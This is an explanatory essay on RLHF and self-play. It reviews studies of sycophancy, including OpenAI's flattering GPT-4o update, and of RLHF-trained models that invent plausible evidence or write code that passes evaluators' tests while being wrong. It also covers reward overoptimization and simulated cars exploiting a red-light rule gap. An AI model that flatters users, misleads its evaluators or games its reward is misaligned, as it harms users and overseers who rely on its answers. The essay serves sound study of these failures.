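*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants praised an argument more if the user claimed to like it. When the user answered "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. A user who tentatively suggested a wrong answer reduced an assistant's accuracy by up to 27%.

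To find out whether human ratings contributed, the researchers took 15,000 of Anthropic's crowdworker comparisons, had GPT-4 describe each pair in terms of 23 features, and fitted a statistical model to predict the workers' choices. Matching the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors. But no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points, and truthfulness also improved it.

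"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" also tested prompts in which a user states one of 266 misconceptions. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the user above a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. A correction with an explanation usually did better, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeing answer still scored higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers also became less reliable at choosing the correction as the misconceptions got harder. They did not hold these beliefs themselves and could not look anything up, so persuasive arguments probably misled them, rather than flattery.

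This was a severe test, because each agreeing answer was the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts. Human ratings are also only part of the cause, since Claude 2 was already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began. Its pretraining and the example answers it had learned from probably contributed.

Agreeing with the user is often correct, and newer measurements take this into account. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three sets of human comparisons. The table shows how much more often people preferred the more agreeable answer than the less agreeable one, in percentage points.

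| Dataset | Who made the comparisons | All claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Anthropic's crowdworkers | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public website that compares models | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 | −2.3 |

Much of the overall lean toward agreement comes from cases where the user was right. When the user was wrong about a moral or personal matter, the website's users strongly favoured agreement, while the Community Alignment annotators slightly favoured correction. This suggests that a developer can reduce sycophancy by choosing different raters and instructions. The researchers did not train models on the three datasets, so they could not measure how much optimisation would amplify a small lean.

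They also tested 14 models with messages written to provoke agreement. The share of answers that wrongly went along with the user ranged from 0.2% to 48% across models, so current training clearly doesn't have to produce sycophancy. Adding a one-paragraph profile of the user before the message raised the rate by an average of 7 percentage points, with increases of 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Because the users were fictional, these figures measure how sensitive the models are, not how often real users encounter the problem.

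On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. The company started to reverse the update three days later because of this sycophancy, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

According to OpenAI's explanation, quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, its sycophantic GPT-4o update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and the changes weakened the primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". *OpenAI rolls back sycophantic GPT-4o update*, a summary on a DeepLearning.AI forum, says the update did well in offline evaluations and a limited user trial. Expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI gave their doubts too little weight. It now treats problems with a model's behaviour as a reason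 to stop a launch.

The update also shows that an assistant can be compatible with its users without behaving in ways people would endorse. An assistant that agrees with everything is easy to get along with, and the users in the trial apparently liked it. But few people would endorse an assistant that encourages a rash decision because encouragement gets clicks.

### Convincing wrong answers

More worryingly, RLHF may make a model's mistakes harder to notice. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this on two tasks in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). In the first, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, picked one of two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the second, it wrote a short program.

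For the reading task, the researchers trained one model with a reward model built for that task and another with a general reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes. For programming, they rewarded code that passed the two simplest available tests, to imitate how people in a pilot study had checked code. They then hired 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students to judge answers the models gave before and after RLHF, allowing 3 minutes per reading question and 10 minutes per program.

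| | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers accepted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely improved. Random guessing would give an error rate of 50% on the reading task, so evaluators of the model trained with the task-specific reward did worse than chance. Lack of effort was not the cause, since readers used their full three minutes both before and after RLHF, and programmers spent slightly longer on the programs written after it. After RLHF, the reading models invented more believable evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The programming model wrote tangled code that passed the evaluators' own tests but was incorrect.

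These results are weaker evidence about ordinary RLHF than they appear. Lukas Fluri, Aaryan Chandna and Micah Carroll report serious problems in the experiment's code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts). During training, the program cut the stories so short that about 86 to 88% of the reading questions became unanswerable. The reward models did not receive the stories, so they could reward an argument for sounding plausible but could not check it against the story.

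Fluri and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, a newer language model and the full stories. This time, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model but went back to the shortened stories, the model learned little, but it didn't get worse as its reward rose. They did not repeat the study with human evaluators or retrain the programming model. The original code had also cut short about a third of that model's problem descriptions.

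The human results still show that people can become worse at judging a model after it has been trained. But the experiment gave the reading model almost no way to earn reward by being right, so it provides little evidence of how often this happens when honest work is also rewarded. When Wen and colleagues trained on true correctness, the model's accuracy improved and its wrong answers misled people far less often. The danger is therefore greatest where neither the raters nor the reward model can check the facts.

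### Too much optimisation

Even with perfect raters, a reward model would be imperfect because it has to generalise from a limited number of comparisons. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens as a policy is optimised more strongly against such a model. Collecting enough human judgments would have been too expensive, so they used a large reward model from the InstructGPT project in place of people. They trained smaller reward models on 100,000 comparisons labelled by this "gold" model, optimised policies against the smaller models, and used the gold model to check the results.

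The gold score rose, reached a peak and fell, while the small model's score continued to climb. The researchers compared reinforcement learning with a simpler method called best-of-$n$, in which the policy writes $n$ answers and the reward model picks one. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the original policy, the gain in the gold score is

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(a-b\log d)$$

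where $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted separately for each method. Larger reward models and more comparisons generally gave better results and less decline. For best-of-$n$, the peak is at $d = a/2b$, and at twice that distance the whole gain has disappeared. With the invented values $a = 1$ and $b = 0.25$, for example, the curve looks like this:

| Answers to choose from | Distance $d$ | Gain in true quality |
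|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| about 6 | 1 | 0.75 |
| about 150 | 2 | 1 |
| about 22,000 | 3 | 0.75 |
| about 24 million | 4 | 0 |

Part of the problem comes from selecting answers by an imperfect score. Suppose each score is the answer's true quality plus an independent error, and both follow bell curves of the same width. Picking high scores then favors good answers and errors that raise the score equally, so only half of the apparent gain is real. This can slow improvement, but it cannot lower quality unless something else also goes wrong, such as a reward model giving very inaccurate scores to answers unlike those in its training data.

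Gao and colleagues found that the KL penalty, which is widely used to prevent this, did not measurably improve the gold score at any given distance from the original policy. Its effect was much like stopping the training early. They caution that other training settings could give a different result.

Overoptimization also occurs in methods that have no separate reward model, such as DPO. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula for overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fits these methods, with GPT-4's judgments as the measure of quality. Longer answers can win comparisons without being better, but correcting for length did not prevent the decline in quality.

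More data helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived how the best achievable gain depends on the number of comparisons $M$ and the permitted KL divergence $K$. It grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\;K\}}$$

If a developer has few comparisons, $\log M$ is the smaller term, and moving the policy further from its starting point brings no benefit and risks making the policy worse. Taken literally, the formula means that doubling the gain requires raising $M$ to the fourth power, for example from a thousand comparisons to a trillion.

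They tested this with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, again with a large reward model in place of people, and the formula fitted the peak scores very well. A curve proportional to $\log M$ fitted almost as well, so the exact shape is uncertain, but both curves rise slowly. Aouad and colleagues also cite research in which combining several reward models, or scoring uncertain answers cautiously, reduced the harm from over-optimisation.

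Comparisons collected during training, like those that prevented the endless rallies in Pong, are probably more valuable than the same number collected at the start. But none of these curves accounts for the raters' own mistakes. Gao and colleagues' gold model learned from InstructGPT's contractors, so if those contractors liked flattery, the experiments counted it as quality.

### Time, expertise and cost

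New comparisons help only if raters can judge the new answers. The readers hired by Wen and colleagues had three minutes for a passage of about 3,700 words, which would take most people about 15 minutes to read. They were wrong more than 40% of the time even before RLHF. Groups of three to five people with no time limit had produced the correct answers, so the readers mainly lacked time.

For specialist work, giving raters more time isn't enough. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, point out that raters without the relevant expertise tend to judge by fluency, confidence and length. They recommend grading advice by its results, such as whether a patient recovers, instead of by whether it satisfied a rater. But they warn that a system trained purely on results could learn to lie to people for their own good, since exaggerating how well a treatment works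 can make patients more likely to take it. They would therefore make honesty a constraint that good results cannot override.

Careful judgments also cost far more than quick ones. In 2017, a comparison of two robot clips cost less than a cent at the US minimum wage. Wen and colleagues paid $3 for a correct judgment on the reading task and $1.50 for an incorrect one. Someone who used the full three minutes for each judgment would earn $30 to $60 an hour, much more than the $10 an hour that Dai gives as the usual maximum in academic studies. At $3 each, 30,000 judgments would cost $90,000 and 300,000 would cost $900,000. The extra $810,000 would raise the achievable gain by only about 11%, according to the formula of Aouad and colleagues.

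How raters are paid can also distort their answers. The programming students earned $9 for a correct verdict given with full confidence, $1 for an incorrect one and $2 for saying they were unsure. A student with no idea would therefore earn $5 on average by guessing confidently. Wen and colleagues deliberately discouraged "unsure" answers and warn readers not to treat the stated confidence levels as true probabilities. Paying per judgment also gives raters a reason to hurry, or to submit a chatbot's answer instead of their own.

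### Helping raters with AI

Developers can use AI openly to support human judgment. Researchers have had models split a task into smaller parts, write tests for code, criticise answers, and debate each other in front of a human judge. Wen and colleagues reviewed such methods in 2024 and found that most had not been tested on subtle errors that mislead people, which are the errors raters most need help with.

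The same researchers tried to detect wrong programs from a model's internal activity. An earlier version of this technique had scored 99.3%, where guessing scores 50%, on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code. On programs from their own RLHF-trained model, the technique did little better than guessing. Success at detecting planted faults is therefore poor evidence that a method will catch faults that training produces by accident.

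AI graders do better when they have reliable information. To measure sycophancy, Bhattacharjee and colleagues built a grader that compares an answer with notes on whether the user's claim is valid. It matched the majority human label on 92% of 299 examples and the experts' agreed verdict on 93% of another 99. This is accurate enough to save a lot of human work, but it cannot show that the grader would catch errors that people miss, because the researchers measured success by agreement with people.

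The grader's instructions also matter a lot. In another experiment, the researchers asked Claude Opus to write rubrics for qualities such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The rubric for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers then trained a small language model on 20 such rubrics, one at a time, and on 20 opposite ones. The models trained to show these qualities wrongly agreed with users 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for those trained on the opposites.

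The difference was only three points, even though the researchers had picked qualities likely to cause trouble. Randomly chosen qualities moved the rate in both directions. But all 20 pairs differed in the same direction, and the gap was still growing when training ended. Replacing human raters with an AI judge can therefore bring back a fault that better human data had reduced.

Instructions can also reduce the problem with little effort. Sharma and colleagues added a short exchange to the Claude 2 reward model's input in which the user asks for truthful answers. The adjusted model selected truthful answers more often, but still did much worse than an ideal judge that could always identify them. On the hardest misconceptions, using the original reward model to choose the best of 4,096 answers produced a sycophantic one about 75% of the time, compared with about 25% for the ideal judge. The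 ideal judge presumably failed because some sets of 4,096 contained no truthful answer.

### The dispute over RLHF research

Paul Christiano, the first author of the 2017 experiments, expected simple forms of RLHF to run into trouble. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), he gives two reasons: people find it hard to evaluate the consequences of an AI system's actions, and a system might behave well until it could cause harm too quickly for anyone to stop it.

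He worked on RLHF anyway because more ambitious methods need the same techniques. Debate and AI-assisted evaluation both train a system on judgments that take a lot of effort to produce, and before 2017 most machine-learning researchers he spoke to thought this was impractical. He also argues that researchers learn more about failures by building a system and studying it than by predicting them in theory.

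*RLHF is the worst possible thing done when facing the alignment problem*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, takes the opposite view, arguing that RLHF speeds up AI development by making AI more useful, and trains away visible signs of misalignment that researchers could have worked on. It also predicts that AI systems will fight each other too fast for people to supervise, and that these conflicts will force the systems to pursue a single goal without limit. Commenters disputed that conflict would have this effect, since people and countries already fight each other without becoming so single-minded. One added that RLHF was probably never meant to give AI human values.

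The disagreement about speed is hard to settle. A commenter on Christiano's essay estimated that ChatGPT had done as much for AI progress as $10 billion of investment, and attributed most of that effect to RLHF. Christiano replied that training on good example conversations would have worked about as well, and that ChatGPT succeeded mainly because it was easy to use and people had not realised how capable language models already were. He guessed that his own work had brought powerful AI forward by a few days. InstructGPT's large lead over GPT-3 doesn't show who is right, because InstructGPT learned from example answers as well as from ratings.

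Christiano has a stronger reply to the charge that RLHF hides problems. Researchers can still train models without it, or train them with weak supervision and have better-informed judges check the results. Wen and colleagues used the second approach when they compared the verdicts of hurried evaluators with answers from people who had no time limit. Christiano also doubts that developers without RLHF would look for deeper solutions, since they could hide the same symptoms with cruder fixes. He considers it an open question whether a system would learn to deceive its overseers despite simple precautions, and says the existing arguments cannot justify 90% confidence that it would.

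But a company under pressure to release a product may skip such checks or ignore their results. Some of OpenAI's expert testers noticed that the GPT-4o update felt wrong, but the company released it anyway because the other results were good. Users noticed the flattery within days, though they would have had much more trouble noticing errors they could not check.

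## Self-play without human data, and what a little human data changes

Some tasks need no raters. The rules of chess determine who has won, so a program can play millions of games against itself and learn from the results. Self-play has produced superhuman players of chess, Go and poker.

Self-play without human data is less reliable when the system has to fit in with people who already have their own way of doing things. A small amount of recorded human behaviour can then make a large difference, though researchers disagree about whether such data is necessary.

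### Why chess needs no human examples

In a two-player zero-sum game, whatever one side gains, the other loses. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that each side of such a game has a strategy that guarantees a certain average result, whatever the opponent does. If $u(\pi,\pi')$ is the first player's average result when the two players use policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$, then

$$\max_{\pi}\min_{\pi'}u(\pi,\pi')=\min_{\pi'}\max_{\pi}u(\pi,\pi')$$

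In a balanced game, where neither side starts with an advantage, a player with this strategy will not lose on average. As Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) explain in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, self-play can in principle solve any finite game of this kind, given enough computing power and memory. Several strategies may offer the same guarantee, but it doesn't matter which one self-play finds. The guarantee holds against every opponent, so a person with an unfamiliar style can do no better against the program than its own copies did.

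Driving has no such guarantee. Suppose two cars meet on an unmarked road. Each driver earns 1 if both keep left or both keep right, and 0 otherwise. If a share $x$ of drivers keep right, then keeping right earns $x$ on average and keeping left earns $1-x$.

A program that starts with random weights might keep right 51% of the time. Its copies do the same, so keeping right gets an average reward of 0.51 and keeping left gets 0.49. Training makes keeping right more common, which increases its advantage, until nearly every copy does it. A program that started at 49% would end up keeping left by the same process.

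Each program then scores a perfect 1 with its own copies, and a car that switched sides alone would score 0. But the program that keeps left would also score 0 among people who keep right. More self-play would not help, because training uses only the self-play score, which is already at its maximum.

Bakhtin and colleagues consider language the clearest example. If agents could send each other any messages, self-play might well produce a working code, but it would almost certainly not be English.

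### DORA and the wrong kind of strength

Diplomacy involves both competition and coordination. Seven players fight over 34 supply centres on a map of Europe, and a player who controls 18 of them wins. Everyone reveals their orders at the same time. In the "no-press" version, players cannot talk, so they can signal their intentions only through their moves.

Attacks usually need support from a second unit, which may belong to another player, and the supporting order must match the attack exactly. Two allies who both want to attack Austria will fail if each expects the other to lead. Either could lead, so different groups of players can settle on opposite arrangements.

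DORA, the agent that Bakhtin and colleagues trained from scratch in 2021, has one network that proposes plausible orders and another that estimates how good the resulting position would be. On each turn, the program narrows the proposals to a few dozen per player and calculates an approximate Nash equilibrium among them. It then trains both networks on the result. Because a player often has more than $10^{20}$ possible actions, the program also makes small changes to promising orders and keeps the changes that work better.

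In a two-player version, France against Austria, DORA played 26 games against five top players, including the highest-ranked one on a popular Diplomacy site. The players could practise against it as much as they liked beforehand. DORA averaged 78% after a correction for luck, which was superhuman. But it had not found the unbeatable strategy the theorem describes, since a program trained specifically to exploit DORA beat it about 90% of the time.

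In the seven-player game, the researchers put one agent among six copies of another. An agent as good as the rest would score one-seventh of the points, or 14.3%. SearchBot, the main opponent, had learned from human games and looked one turn ahead.

| Single agent | Six opponents | Single agent's score |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA, first run | DORA, second run | 7.5% |
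| DORA, second run | DORA, first run | 3.2% |
| Agent started from human data | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Agent started from human data | DORA | 3.2% |

SearchBot did far worse among DORAs than DORA did among SearchBots, so DORA was not simply a weak player. The two DORA runs, which used the same method with different random seeds, also did badly with each other. Most likely, each run settled on its own conventions, as the left-hand and right-hand drivers did.

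DORA could still beat sufficiently weak human-like opponents. It scored 22.8% against six copies of DipNet, an older program that imitates human players without looking ahead.

The agent that started from human data did much better among SearchBots, but only when the researchers stopped its training early and froze the network that proposed orders during the training games, so that it kept suggesting moves a person might make. Self-play gradually erased the human conventions that the agent had started with. With six times as much training, its score fell from 36.3% to 28.4%. A version whose proposal network was not frozen scored 20.5%, and 18.6% after further training.

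### piKL: a penalty for playing unlike people

A more direct remedy is to keep pulling the agent towards human play throughout training. The method that Bakhtin and colleagues extended in 2022, called piKL, gives each player $i$ the objective

$$u_i(\pi_i,\pi_{-i})-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_i\,\|\,\tau_i)$$

where $\pi_i$ is the player's policy, $\pi_{-i}$ stands for everyone else's policies, $u_i$ is the expected game score, and $\tau_i$ is the human anchor, fitted here to recorded games. As with the exact optimum in RLHF, the best reply multiplies the anchor's probability for each action by $\exp(u/\lambda)$, where $u$ is that action's expected score, before rescaling.

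This can solve the problem of the unmarked road. Suppose the recorded drivers keep right 99% of the time. With $\lambda = 1$, the only stable outcome is that the trained cars keep right 99.6% of the time. With $\lambda = 0.1$, keeping left 99.5% of the time is also stable, because when nearly every other car keeps left, the reward for joining them outweighs the penalty for departing from human behaviour. The anchor therefore has to be strong enough to rule out keeping left, or training has to start close enough to the human convention.

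The objective has the same form as RLHF's, a reward minus a KL penalty, but human influence enters in a different place.

| | RLHF | piKL |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the reward | A model of raters' choices | The game's own score |
| Reference policy | Often an earlier version of the same model | A policy fitted to recorded human play |
| Main purpose of the penalty | To keep outputs where the reward model is accurate | To keep play compatible with human conventions |
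| Result of removing the penalty | The policy pursues the reward model's score, errors included | The policy pursues the game score by any convention |

Raters' preferences still shape the reward in RLHF if the developer removes the penalty, whereas in piKL the penalty is the only part of the objective that contains information about people. Its effect also depends on the other players, because the best move in Diplomacy depends on what allies and enemies do.

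Bakhtin and colleagues replaced the single $\lambda$ with a range of values in their agent, Diplodocus. It models the other players as a mixture of types, some of whom stick closely to human habits while others mostly play to win. It uses a very small $\lambda$ for most of its own moves, so it plays to win against opponents that it models as behaving like people. Training against exact imitations of human players would be less useful, because imitation networks make blunders that real players would avoid.

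In a tournament of 200 games, 62 people, from beginners to experts, played against four agents: two versions of Diplodocus, DORA, and BRBot, which had trained against a fixed imitation of human play. Each game had one agent and six people, who knew that one player was a machine but not which one.

| Player | Rank by Elo | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 1 | 27% ± 4 |
| Best-ranked human | 2 | 25% ± 6 |
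| Diplodocus-Low | 3 | 26% ± 4 |
| BRBot | 6 | 23% ± 4 |
| DORA | 32 | 13% ± 3 |

The ranking covers the 43 participants, human and machine, who played at least five games. Bakhtin and colleagues caution that the margins of error are too wide to conclude that Diplodocus is better than the best people or clearly better than BRBot. The gap between Diplodocus and DORA, which scored slightly below par, is much more convincing.

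Three expert players then reviewed some of the games without knowing which agent was which. One said that DORA seemed to misjudge what people were likely to do and did not account for vindictiveness. Another said it tended to annoy many players. All three picked a version of Diplodocus as the strongest agent and as the one they would most like to cooperate with, but they disagreed about which version. One expert called Diplodocus-Low "exceptional" and another called it "very weak", so these opinions are only rough evidence about the agents' quality.

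### Half an hour of human driving

*Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse and colleagues, June 2026) measured how much human data an anchor needs. The researchers trained simulated cars from scratch with a reward of +1 for reaching a destination and −1 for colliding or leaving the road. They fitted the anchors to between 10 minutes and 30 hours of driving from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a set of nine-second recordings of real traffic.

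Each policy trained on the equivalent of about 63 years of driving, which took 15 hours on one consumer graphics card. The researchers tested the policies in replayed traffic, using 10,000 new scenes. For comparison, they included SMART, a model trained by imitation on the full dataset.

| Method | Human driving used | All collisions | At-fault collisions | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play alone | None | 2.7% | 2.1% | 0.6% |
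| Self-play with anchor | 10 minutes | 3.9% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| Self-play with anchor | 30 minutes | 2.0% | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| Self-play with anchor | 3 hours | 1.6% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| Self-play with anchor | 30 hours | 1.4% | 0.8% | 1.1% |
| Imitation (SMART) | 52 days | 4.4% | 1.6% | 1.1% |

Adding 30 minutes of human driving data to self-play cut at-fault collisions by two-thirds, to less than half the imitation model's rate. The remaining collisions were also less severe. After self-play alone, 23.3% of collisions changed the car's speed by more than 15 miles per hour, compared with 2.0% for an anchored policy.

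The anchored cars kept more distance, cut in less often and gave way more often at intersections. They also took an average of 6.4 seconds to complete a scene, compared with 3.8 for the unanchored cars. Reinforcement learning usually values an early reward more than a late one, so the unanchored cars rushed. Some of the improvement may therefore come from slower driving rather than from learning how people coordinate, and a speed limit in the reward could also have slowed the cars.

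The penalty in this study is $\mathrm{KL}(\tau\,\|\,\pi)$, the reverse of piKL's $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\tau)$. Suppose people give way 99% of the time in some situation, and the trained car does so only half the time. The piKL penalty is then 1.61 and the driving penalty is 0.64. If people give way half the time and the car does so 99% of the time, the two values swap. The piKL penalty mainly discourages a policy from often doing what people rarely do, while the driving penalty mainly discourages it from rarely doing what people often do.

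The other results in the table are less impressive. With the 30-minute anchor, total collisions fell only from 2.7% to 2.0%, and departures from the road more than doubled. The anchor clearly changed how the cars failed, but the two rates add up to about the same total, 3.3% for self-play alone and 3.4% with the anchor.

Ten minutes of data raised total collisions, although at-fault collisions fell. A collision counts as at-fault only if the car was moving towards a vehicle in front of it, so being hit from behind does not count. Replayed vehicles cannot brake, so they may run into a slow, cautious car that a real driver would have avoided. The test could therefore make anchored cars look worse than they would be on a real road. It could also make them look better, because real drivers respond to a car's mistakes in ways that a recording cannot. Cornelisse and colleagues say it remains an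 open question how well their results carry over to real roads.

The best anchored policies had at-fault collisions in 2.1 to 2.8% of runs on the 200 scenes with the most crossing paths. Some of these collisions may have been unavoidable, because replayed cars cut in abruptly.

The training also used human data beyond the half hour of driving. The self-play scenes took their road layouts, starting positions and destinations from up to 50,000 recordings of real traffic. With only 10 such scenes, even the policy with the 30-minute anchor had an at-fault rate of about 14%. Scene data is much cheaper to collect than expert driving, but it still shows where people drive and where they want to go.

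Other researchers have used far more human data for the anchor. *SPACeR* (2025) uses a large model of human traffic to reward self-play agents for human-like behaviour. Cornelisse and colleagues note that this model was trained on the full Waymo dataset.

### Coordination without human data

Some researchers have tried to make agents human-compatible without any recordings of people. One approach is to stop self-play from settling on arbitrary conventions. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) introduces a method for this. "Zero-shot" means that the partners have never met.

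In one example game, two strangers each choose one of ten levers. If they choose the same lever, they score 1 point for any of the first nine and 0.9 for the tenth. If they choose different levers, they score nothing. Self-play settles on one of the nine, because a program and its copy can agree on it during training. Two programs trained separately then choose the same lever only one time in nine, so they score 0.11 on average. The tenth lever is the only one that stands out, so two sensible strangers should choose it and score 0.9.

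Other-play finds this answer by randomly relabelling whatever the rules treat as interchangeable:

$$\pi^{*}=\arg\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{\phi\sim\Phi}\big[J(\pi^{1},\phi(\pi^{2}))\big]$$

Here $J$ is the expected score, $\pi^1$ and $\pi^2$ are the two players' parts of the policy, and $\Phi$ is the set of relabellings that leave the game unchanged. Each player must do well with a partner whose labels may differ, so an agreement such as "we always use lever 4" stops working.

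On the unmarked road, "left" and "right" are interchangeable labels too. Other-play therefore has no basis for preferring either side, and its cars would pass safely only half the time. If they could also slow to a crawl and squeeze past each other for a reward of 0.6, other-play would choose that. This makes sense between strangers with no shared customs, but it would frustrate drivers in a country where everyone already keeps right. Which side people keep to is a historical fact that can't be worked out from the rules of the game.

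Hu and colleagues tested other-play on Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see their partner's cards but not their own. Players build coloured stacks of cards in order, give each other a limited number of hints, and can score up to 25 points. Agents trained by ordinary self-play developed private codes. One agent used a colour hint to mean "discard your first card", while an agent from another training run read the same hint as "play your second card".

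The researchers recruited 20 members of a board game club, who knew Hanabi but were not experts. Each played one game with an other-play bot and one with a leading self-play bot. With the other-play bot, people averaged 15.75 points and lost all their lives in 45% of games. With the self-play bot, they averaged 9.15 points and lost all their lives in 85% of games. Each deck was played with both bots, by different people, and the other-play bot did better on 15 decks, tied on two and did worse on three.

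Scores with other bots were a poor guide to scores with people. The self-play bot scored about 24 with itself and 21 with bots trained the same way from other random seeds, but it averaged less than half of that with people. The other-play result is also less remarkable when compared with an earlier study, in which people averaged around 15 points with a bot whose rules a programmer had written for playing with people. This comparison is rough because the two studies had different participants. Bakhtin and colleagues cite another Hanabi study with human partners, by Siu and colleagues (2021), as evidence that simple extensions of self-play do badly with people.

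Other-play also needs someone to specify which parts of the game are interchangeable. Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022) avoided this in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* by training a series of agents, each to play well with the agent one level below. They trained all the levels at the same time and got competitive results with unfamiliar partners, which included a bot built to play like a person but no human players.

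### Practice partners in Overcooked

Another approach is to train an agent with many different partners. *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021) does this with a method called fictitious co-play. Developers first use self-play to train a pool of agents with different habits, then train a final agent to work well with all of them. They hope a person will resemble some partner in the pool closely enough that the final agent will work well with that person too.

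The researchers tested this on Overcooked, a game in which two players share a kitchen and prepare soups. They had 114 people each play 20 rounds with a variety of agents. Bakhtin and colleagues say that methods of this kind, including other-play, have had some success in simplified settings, but that nobody has shown them to be competitive with people in large collaborative games.

The pool can also leave out human preferences. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives an example in which tomato soup takes many more steps than onion soup, so every agent in the pool learns to make onion soup. When a human partner who dislikes onions starts collecting tomatoes, the final agent gets in the way and spoils the soup. The pool needs partners who prefer tomatoes even though the game rewards onions, not just more onion cooks with different habits, and someone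 has to think of including them.

People can do some of the adapting themselves. *Tackling Cooperative Incompatibility for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2023) reports an Overcooked study with 130 valid participants in which an agent called MEP always moved counterclockwise around one of the kitchens. People easily adapted by choosing the opposite direction. More than half of them had never played the game, so they had few habits to give up. MEP's convention was as arbitrary as keeping left, but people could see it easily and get it wrong the first time without harm, a chance that drivers don't have when they meet an unfamiliar convention at high speed.

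### GIGAFLOW and the human knowledge in its reward

The most impressive case for training without human driving data is GIGAFLOW, which Apple researchers Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) describe in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*. They trained its policy on 1.6 billion kilometres of simulated driving, about 9,500 years of experience, with no examples of human driving. It then beat specialised systems on three driving benchmarks, two of which use scenes from real traffic. In a long simulation, it averaged more than 3 million kilometres between incidents.

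The GIGAFLOW researchers call their reward function "minimalistic", while Cornelisse and colleagues count nine individually tuned terms in it. Both descriptions are fair, because the terms are simple but contain a good deal of human knowledge. The function rewards cars for reaching their goals, staying near the centre of a lane and pointing along it, and penalises them for collisions, running red lights or stop signs, and harsh acceleration. GIGAFLOW also varies the weights on these terms from car to car, so the policy has to handle both cautious and reckless drivers.

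The lane terms in the reward help determine which side of the road GIGAFLOW drives on. They favour following the lanes, and the map shows where the lanes are and which way they run. One of the benchmarks includes places where people drive on the left and others where they drive on the right. GIGAFLOW did well on it, but people had already put the convention into the map.

*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) describes an attempt to reproduce the approach with a map of Tartu, Estonia. The researchers did not reward the cars for yielding at the lines that mark stop and yield signs. In 63 test scenes, one car approached on a main road and another on a side road behind such a line. The cars never collided, but in 59% of scenes the car on the main road gave way, although the law required the other car to. Hiding the lines changed which car yielded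 in only one scene.

The cars had therefore learned to negotiate junctions in a way that works but that people do not use. They also behaved oddly towards pedestrians. They stopped for someone waiting at a crosswalk in 39% of scenes, and when the pedestrian was already crossing, they usually avoided a collision by passing behind them.

Some cars also exploited a gap in the red-light rule. The stop line covered only the lane entering the junction, so a car could avoid the penalty by going around it through the oncoming lane. Cars did this in about 16% of the 110 red-light violations the researchers inspected.

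These failures do not show that GIGAFLOW has the same faults. The Tartu networks were about a tenth of the size and had far less driving experience, and Sisask and colleagues could not tell from the GIGAFLOW paper exactly how GIGAFLOW rewarded behaviour at stop lines. They suggest that larger models and better rewards might help. But they have not found a general way to calculate whether a car has yielded properly, so they also suggest learning to judge this from human driving, as Cornelisse and colleagues do.

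The opposite worry is that an anchor could limit what a system learns. *TerraZero* (2026) objects that an earlier anchored method keeps self-play from exploring beyond the recorded driving behaviour. This would matter most in emergencies, where people may have few useful habits and a machine could find a better response. In principle, a developer could weaken the anchor in such situations, but would first have to decide which situations qualify.

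For ordinary driving, the evidence favours using a little human data where it is available. Half an hour of data replaced much of the work of designing a reward, although no test with live drivers has yet compared an anchored policy with GIGAFLOW. Self-play without recordings remains attractive for tasks that have few established conventions, or whose conventions a programmer can easily write down.

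### What an anchor passes on

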